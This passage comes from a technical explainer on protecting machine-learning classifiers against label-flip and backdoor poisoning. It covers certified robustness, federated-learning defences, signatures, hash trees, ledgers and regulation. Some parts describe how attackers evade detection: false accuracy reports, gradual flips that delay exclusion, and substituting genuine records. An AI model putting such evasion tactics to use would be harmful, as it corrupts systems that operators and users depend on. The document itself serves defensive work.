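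It is less clear how far these guarantees apply to ordinary neural networks, because the certificate is exact only for infinitely wide ones. A real network's outputs approach those of the kernel machine as its layers widen, but a prediction near the decision boundary could still differ. The network used on CIFAR-10 had one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, so it could compute only a linear function of embeddings that another network had learned without labels. This design suits an operator who trains a small classifier on frozen embeddings, but its certificate does not cover a deep network that learns its own embeddings from the labels.

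The small C may also reduce accuracy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed competitive, but an operator would need to check this on their own data.

### Attackers who change features as well

Many attackers who can edit a label can also edit the features stored beside it. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends smoothing to cover both kinds of edit. The defender specifies how many training examples the attacker can change, how far each example's features can move, whether labels can change, and how far the attacker can alter the input at prediction time.

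One defence trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data, with noise added to the features and optionally to the labels. Sampling alone removes much of the attack. If 2% of the examples are corrupted, a sample of 50 contains one corrupted example on average, and about 36% of samples contain none.

To certify a prediction, the method limits how much the attack can change the distribution of noisy samples. It measures this with f-divergences, a group of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of f(P/Q), taken over Q. If the attacker changes m of n examples and each sample has k of them, drawn with replacement, the divergence is at most

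Σₛ Pr(s) δ(s)

where Pr(s) is the binomial probability that s of the k examples are corrupted, and δ(s) is the largest divergence that s corrupted examples can cause. Given this limit and the winner's and runner-up's shares of the vote, a small optimisation problem determines whether the runner-up could win. The advantage of this approach is that a defender can change the kind of noise or the assumed attacker without deriving a new proof from the start.

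The published figures cover two attackers, one of whom can change both the features and the labels of training examples. Against this attacker, the method still certified some predictions on handwritten ones and sevens when 3.5% of the training examples were corrupted. An attacker who can only flip labels is a weaker version of this one, so the guarantee still applies, but it probably understates how many flipped labels the classifier could tolerate.

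The other attacker plants a backdoor by making small changes to the features of training examples and of the input. With 2% of the examples corrupted, certified accuracy on the same digits was over 45%, while an earlier method, RAB, gave no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% were corrupted. Because this attacker doesn't change any labels, the result is not evidence of protection against label flips.

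Adding noise to the labels improved on sampling alone only in tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea explain that a model can still learn from noisy features because they contain a lot of repeated information, but each example has only one label. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the experiments trained 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because the vote shares come from a finite number of models, the certificates hold with high confidence (99.9% in these experiments) rather than certainty.

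### Training across many devices

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each client trains the model on its own examples and sends back an updated model, and the server averages the updates. The server never sees the labels, so it can't clean them.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use the clients' own data to detect false labels. The method repeats these steps in every round of training:

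1. Each client tests the current shared model on its own labelled examples and reports the accuracy. If most clients are honest, the model will score badly on flipped labels.
2. The server compares each report with the average. A client below the average loses trust in proportion to the square of the difference, and a client above it gains trust in the same way.
3. The server averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients with more trust. From the third round on, it counts how often each client's trust is below a fixed threshold, and excludes the client after six such rounds.

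In the experiments, 40% of clients swapped all their labels in fixed pairs, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. AntiFLipper excluded every malicious client and no honest ones, within 11 rounds on the handwritten digits and 18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the shared model's accuracy, averaged over all rounds. In the "uneven" rows, the mix of classes differed between clients. "Median" takes the middle value of each weight across clients, and FLAME is an earlier defence that groups similar updates.

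| Data | Plain averaging | Median | FLAME | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, even | 51.9% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Handwritten digits, uneven | 54.0% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, even | 47.2% | 63.9% | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 51.0% | 60.9% | 37.8% | 68.2% |

AntiFLipper's main gain over other defences was speed. With digit data divided evenly among clients, the server took 3 milliseconds per round to combine the updates, compared with 46 for FLAME. This excludes the work AntiFLipper gives the clients, which Rahman and colleagues estimate adds 11% to training. Testing the model on a tenth of each client's data cuts this to about 1%, with similar or better accuracy.

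AntiFLipper relies on clients running protected code that the attacker can't alter. Without this protection, a malicious client could flip its labels and falsely report an average accuracy, which the method could not detect. Secure hardware or a program that can prove it is unmodified might provide the protection, but Rahman and colleagues did not build or test either.

Even with protected code, an attacker could delay detection by flipping fewer labels. Suppose 40 of 100 clients flip just enough labels to bring their accuracy five points below that of the honest clients. Each is then three points below the average and loses 0.1 × 0.03² = 0.00009 of trust per round. Clients start with a trust of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.0005, so the server would take more than 100 rounds to count one low score against them. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested such attacks.

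The method may also exclude honest clients whose data is unusual. A hospital that treats mostly rare diseases could score below average in every round, just as a malicious client would. The experiments included some differences between clients, but Rahman and colleagues did not test larger ones.

### Labels changed after training

All these methods act on labels during training, so they will not detect a later change to a cleaned label stored in a gallery.

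A few certificates still limit the damage from changes to stored labels, including nearest-neighbour certificates and the one for a support vector machine with a very small C. But they do not detect changes, and an attacker who goes unnoticed can keep flipping labels until the flips exceed the limit. To detect a change, the operator has to check the stored label itself, for example against a digital signature.

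## Protecting stored labels and features from alteration

A signature that covers only a label gives little protection. In a malware detector, for example, an attacker can copy a signed "benign" label from a harmless file's record into a malicious file's record, and the signature will still verify. To prevent this, the operator has to sign the label together with information that uniquely identifies the record.

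### What the signature has to cover

The signed bundle needs five parts:

- the record's identifier, so that nobody can move the label to another record
- the features, or a hash of them, so that nobody can put different features under the same label
- the label
- the name of the person or program that assigned it
- the time of the event and the time of labelling, since a changed event time can make a feature store join the label to the wrong features

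An attacker can get the effect of a label flip by replacing the content behind a label. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes image collections that list only web addresses and captions. Anyone who buys an expired domain from such a list can replace the image, leaving the caption attached to the wrong picture. According to the guidance, roughly $1,000 is often enough to buy the control needed for effective poisoning, and $60 is enough in some cases. Storing a hash of each original image in the list would expose the replacement.

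Published designs cover different parts of the bundle. *Poisoned Acoustics* hashes each recording's identifier and label together with hashes of its sound file and features, but leaves out the labeller and the date. In *Sentry*, a system for checking datasets and models on graphics processors, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe a hash of the raw data with the label stored beside it, so a label flip would leave the hash unchanged. Including the label in the hash would add only a few bytes to the 3,072 bytes of a CIFAR-10 image.

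The software also has to mark where each part of the bundle ends. If it joins the parts without marking them, record 12 with label 1 and record 1 with label 21 both become "121" and get the same hash. The list of class names needs protection too, because swapping two names changes the meaning of every label for those two classes.

Embeddings change whenever the operator updates the network that computes them, so if a reviewer signed the label and the embedding together, every update would invalidate the signature. One solution is to use two signatures. The reviewer signs the label together with a hash of the original file, and the program that computes embeddings signs the embedding together with the same hash and the network's version. The shared hash links the label to the embedding, and after an update only the program has to sign again.

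### Hashes, keyed codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. In a toy version, each record has a number i, one feature x and a label y, which is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and the hash is the remainder when 10i + 3x + 40y is divided by 97. Record 3 has a feature of 20 and is malicious, so the sum is 130 and the hash is 33. Flipping its label to benign changes the hash to 90.

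An attacker can easily defeat the toy function by flipping the label and raising the feature from 20 to 98, which gives 33 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash involves no secret, so an attacker who edits a record can also compute its new hash. Storing the hash beside the record therefore protects only against accidental changes. The operator has to keep a reference copy of the hash where the attacker can't overwrite it.

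A keyed code, also called a message authentication code, solves this by including a secret key in the calculation. In the toy system, let the code be the remainder when 3 × key + 5 × hash is divided by 97. With a key of 23, record 3 has the code 40. After the flip it would need the code 34, which the attacker can't calculate without the key. Anyone could work out this toy key from one record and its code, but standard methods such as HMAC prevent that. The operator can now store the code beside the record, but every program that checks codes needs the key and could also forge them. If the scanning service checks its own labels this way, an attacker who takes over the service can create valid codes for flipped labels.

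A digital signature uses one key for signing and another for checking. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the signer raises the hash to the power 77 and takes the remainder after division by 119. For record 3, the hash is 33 and the resulting signature is 101. A checker raises 101 to the power 5, takes the remainder after division by 119 and gets 33, the original hash. After the flip, the record's hash is 90, which no longer matches. The numbers 5 and 119 can be public while 77 stays secret, so the scanning service can check labels without being able to sign them.

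This toy key is weak because anyone can factor 119 into 7 × 17 and use those factors to calculate 77. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no ordinary computer can factor. A large quantum computer could, so the NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. *Poisoned Acoustics* uses one, ML-DSA-65, to stop an attacker from saving signed records today and forging histories later. This matters most to an operator who may need to prove years from now which data a model was trained on.

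### Finding one changed row among millions

Signing every record separately doesn't show whether someone has deleted a record. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, covers the whole collection with one signature. It hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, is left.

In an example with four records, the combined hash of a left hash a and a right hash b is the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 97. The table shows every value before and after someone flips the label of record 3.

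| Part of the tree | Original | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 (feature 12, malicious) | 86 | 86 |
| Record 2 (feature 7, benign) | 41 | 41 |
| Record 3 (feature 20, malicious) | 33 | 90 |
| Record 4 (feature 8, benign) | 64 | 64 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 75 | 75 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 31 | 8 |
| Root | 89 | 71 |

The operator signs the root, 89. A checker who rebuilds the tree gets 71 and knows that something has changed. To find the change, the checker compares the rebuilt tree with a saved copy. The left half still gives 75, so the change is in the right half, where only record 3 differs. A tree over the 3,238,315 files of EMBER2024 would have 22 levels of pairs, so after hashing all the rows once, the checker would need to compare at most 44 hashes to find one altered row.

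The tree can also prove that a single record belongs to the collection. For record 3, a checker needs only the record, the signed root and the values 64 and 75. The checker hashes the record to get 33, combines 33 with 64 to get 31, combines 75 with 31 to get 89, and compares 89 with the signed root. For EMBER2024, the proof would take 22 hashes, or 704 bytes with SHA-256.

Each record's hash should include the record's position, written here as i, to tie the record to its place in the order. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking that an outside company has trained a model as agreed, also includes the position in each hash.

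Training usually shuffles the data, so a hash tree is awkward to rebuild during training. Gan and Ghodsi instead add the record hashes, because a sum doesn't depend on their order. In the toy example, the four hashes add up to 224, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 97. With the flipped label, the remainder is 87. Plain addition is easy to forge, so their method adds long lists of numbers. The sum can't show which record changed, and it is complete only after the last batch. By then the model has already trained on the false label, so the operator has to discard the model.

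They measured the overhead on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 40,000 text examples. With batches of 32, hashing and signature checks took 13% of the data-loading and preparation time for the images and 5% for the text. On an ordinary processor, the shares were 41% and 76%. Storing a hash for every example made the datasets 6.5% and 5% larger. This overhead is modest, particularly since the time percentages exclude training. However, they tested raw images and text, and the figures could differ for short feature rows.

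### Restoring an old version

An attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to reuse an old one. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that antivirus products missed at first. Suppose an operator signed records labeling these files benign, and later signed new records with the corrected labels. The old signatures are still valid, so anyone who restores the old records changes the labels back to benign, and every signature check passes.

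A version number inside the signed bundle helps only if the checker knows the latest number. Numbering the whole collection and signing that number with the root of the hash tree is easier than tracking a separate number for each of three million records. The checker then has to store only the latest collection number, in a place the attacker can't write to, and reject anything older.

An append-only log also keeps the history. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* describes such a log built into SQL Server 2022 and Azure SQL Database. The database hashes the rows changed by each transaction into a tree, combines the transactions into a block, and hashes each block together with the previous one. It also keeps the previous value of every changed row. The hash of the latest block, called the digest,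 goes to external storage that nobody can overwrite.

The ledger cannot prevent an administrator from editing the database files directly, but a later check against the digests will expose the edit. The digests must be protected, since someone who can change both the files and the digests can make them agree. An edit made before the next digest leaves the database may also go undetected, so frequent digests are safer. Someone also has to run the check, and Vanhove (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, says that many customers turn on the ledger but never verify it.

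The ledger has been available in Azure SQL Database since May 2022, according to Microsoft's *Ledger now generally available in Azure SQL Database* (2022). Microsoft's examples of its use include vaccination records, and an operator could also use it for a label table. The ledger would record a false label from an authorised account like any other change, but it would also keep the old label for comparison.

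Operators also have good reasons to restore old data. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping versions of data and models so that a company can quickly return to a good one after an attack. The operator should sign the restored labels again under a new version number to distinguish the restoration from an attacker's rollback.

### Who may change a label

Separate write permissions limit what an attacker can do with one stolen account. The program that computes features does not need permission to change labels, and reviewers who correct labels do not need permission to change features. The scanning service needs neither permission, and if it has neither, a leak of its password would not let an attacker flip a label.

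The permissions have to cover the underlying storage as well as the software in front of it. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's report on security tests by IBM, shows that someone with write access to storage could replace a stored model, even with read-only access to the registry that listed it. An operator could make the same mistake with labels by restricting the feature store's interface but leaving its files open to every data scientist.

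If the feature store signs whatever its own account writes, an attacker who exploits a flaw like those in Feast can get valid signatures for false labels. Signing on the reviewer's own device, or on a separate server that checks who is requesting the signature, avoids this.

To protect against one dishonest or careless reviewer, the classifier or training job could accept a changed label only with signatures from two people. This may be practical for corrections, since the 6,315 changed labels in EMBER2024 came from files collected over 16 months, or about 13 a day. Approving more than three million new labels by hand is not feasible, so an operator might require a second approval only for changes and for new labels that differ from their neighbours. The second reviewer should probably label the file without seeing the first answer, since it is easy to approve a colleague's decision without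 checking it.

Even two signatures show only who approved a label. If the antivirus products all miss a malicious file, a program that is working correctly will still sign the wrong label. Similarly, the NSA acknowledges that signed information about where media came from does not by itself show whether the content is true. If a reviewer is compromised, signed records let the operator find every label from that reviewer and check those first.

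### Checks when the classifier loads

A training job should verify the signed root before it reads any labels, and stop if the check fails. *Poisoned Acoustics* implements this. The NSA recommends aborting training and auditing the whole database after a failed check.

The simplest way to protect a deployed support vector machine is to sign the whole model file, including the coefficients, the offset and the class names. The program should load the exact bytes it checked. If it reopens the file after checking it, an attacker can replace the file in between.

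Tools for signing models are already in use. Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of a free model-signing library. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. As with Microsoft's ledger, users can skip the check. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has them download the signature and run a separate command.

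Signing datasets is less advanced, and Google named it as a future goal. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe a prototype they built at Intel that keeps signed records of datasets and models through every step of training. They point out that a dishonest producer may misstate what went into a model, so a chain of valid signatures can still begin with a false statement.

A gallery or vector database changes too often to be verified only once, at start-up. With k = 5, the classifier could instead verify each of the five records it uses to vote. In a store the size of EMBER2024, that takes about 115 hashes per prediction, probably well under a millisecond. But these checks show only that the five records are genuine. An attacker who controls the database can leave out the true nearest neighbours and return five other genuine records, which changes the vote without changing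 a label. To prevent this, the classifier has to search a copy that it has verified in full.

### Checks in memory

Attacks such as Rowhammer change values after loading, so a model can be altered even if its file is intact. The program can repeat the hash check while it runs, which takes little computation for a support vector machine. LIBSVM's sample model has 132 support vectors, so its coefficients take up 1,056 bytes, and a program could hash them before every prediction. The zero-sum check takes even less computation but misses pairs of flips that cancel out.

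Large neural networks are harder to check by hashing. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their fastest version on a graphics processor was up to 269 times faster, which makes regular checks more practical.

Operators can also compare the model's outputs with those of a second model. Abumandour and colleagues tested one such defence, DeepDyve, against their attack on neural networks. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't restore the correct outputs, so an operator still needs a clean copy to reload.

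All these checks fail if the attacker controls the program that runs them. Trusted hardware can isolate the program and its memory from the rest of the computer. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work in which language models ran less than 10% slower inside such hardware. Their own design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that exploit side effects such as timing.

### Test inputs with known answers

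Operators can also test the classifier itself by regularly running a trusted set of examples with known answers, as InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, an article for software developers, recommends. This requires no access to the stored labels, but random examples are unlikely to reveal a single flipped label. In a nearest-neighbour store the size of EMBER2024, a thousand random test files would have, on average, at most about a 1 in 650 chance of involving any given label.

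For a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, the support vectors make much better test inputs, because flipping an example's label changes the score most at that example. The operator can save the scores of all the support vectors before deployment and compare them with the scores returned later. If the support vectors are distinct and the bias term b stays the same, no set of flips can leave every score unchanged, because the matrix of similarities between the support vectors is invertible. The comparison therefore catches pairs of flips that the zero-sum check misses. It is useful when the machine runs on someone else's server and returns scores, although a dishonest host could still program the server to recognise the test inputs and return the saved scores.

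After retraining, the tests should cover each class separately. AWS advises comparing the new model with earlier ones on the same test data and looking for specific areas where it performs worse. A small test set can be enough if the damage is broad. The attack in *Poisoned Acoustics* made the network misclassify 95.7% of trucks, so if each truck is an independent test, the chance that the network would classify three in a row correctly is less than 1 in 10,000. The paper lists accuracy for each class as a control that detects label flips but not backdoors.

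### Keeping fewer labels and examples

An operator can also remove the stored labels by reducing a linear support vector machine to its weights and offset and deleting the rest. With the EMBER2024 features and 10,000 support vectors, this replaces about 25.7 million feature values with 2,569 numbers.

The weights still need protection. In Raghapur and Stamp's experiment, changing five bits ruined a linear malware detector. The smaller model may therefore be easier to damage than the larger one, but it is also easier to sign and check.

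Random features, described earlier as a step towards differential privacy, can approximate a kernel machine with a linear one. They replace the radial basis function kernel between two inputs x and x′ with the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over D random vectors ω. If the true similarity is k, the typical error is (1 − k²)/√(2D), which is at most about 0.07 for D = 100 and 0.007 for D = 10,000. The linear model stores the random vectors and the weights but no training examples.

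Other approximations, such as Raghapur and Stamp's "explicit" kernel machine, compare every input with a set of training examples called anchor points. The resulting model stores no labels, but it still contains those examples. Raghapur and Stamp's machine contains 300 apps. If it contained 300 patient records instead, anyone with the file could read them. The operator could instead use the centres of large groups of patients as anchors, though the centre of a very small group may closely resemble a real person.

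A nearest-neighbour classifier can reduce what it stores by keeping one average embedding for each malware family. This leaves fewer labels to sign and check, but a single flip could mislabel a whole family.

Keeping less data in the deployed model doesn't protect the training data. The operator still needs the training data for retraining and should keep it on a separate system.

### Which protection stops which attack

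In this table, "no" means that the measure gives no direct protection against the attack.

| Protection | Flip in storage | Flip before retraining | Wrong label signed at its source | Insider with signing rights | Reading the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the label alone | Misses labels copied from other records | Misses labels copied from other records | No | No | No |
| Signature on the whole record | Detects it, except for restored old records | Detects it, except for restored old records | No | Identifies the signer | No |
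| Version number and append-only log | Exposes restored old labels | Exposes restored old labels | No | Preserves the earlier label | No |
| Separate write permissions | Stop accounts without label rights | Stop accounts without label rights | No | No | No |
| Two signatures for each change | Detects changes without both | Detects changes without both | Helps if the second reviewer disagrees | Stops one insider from changing a label alone | No |
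| Signature check at loading | Detects earlier edits | Detects edits made before training | No | No | No |
| Repeated check in memory | Detects edits made after loading | No | No | No | No |
| Test inputs with known answers | Help if a tested output changes | Help if a tested output changes | Help if a tested output changes | Help if a tested output changes | No |
| Label cleaning and certificates | Some certificates limit the effect | Correct or limit some flips | Correct or limit some errors | Correct or limit some flips | No |
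| Model reduced to one weight vector | Leaves no label to flip | No | No | No | Leaves no training rows in the model |
| Encryption | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | No | Protects a stolen copy without its key |

A small team could start with signatures on whole records, a version number stored separately, and an automatic check before every training job and model load. These steps protect against an outside attacker who edits a database or file. Wrong labels from authorised sources require independent review or a training method that tolerates them.

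### Official guidance and law

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends many of these measures. It advises organisations to verify data with hashes, have each person sign the changes they make, and keep a signed, append-only record. Each lasting change to an item should become a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, although operators may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. The guidance is advisory. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

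The guidance suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from changing data, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely come from an attack. This could mislead an operator worried about label flips. The attack in *Poisoned Acoustics* left overall accuracy unchanged, so an operator who waited for a dramatic drop would have missed it.

AI 100-2, in which the US standards institute NIST classifies attacks on AI and ways to reduce them, is also voluntary, according to NIST's announcement of the final version. For general controls on systems such as databases, the NSA guidance refers readers to another NIST document, SP 800-53.

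Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, which would include label flips before retraining. Systems must also be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their outputs, which would cover many flips in storage. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, hash trees or any other method.

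These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A hospital's diagnostic classifier could therefore have until August 2028, while an ordinary malware detector may not count as high-risk.
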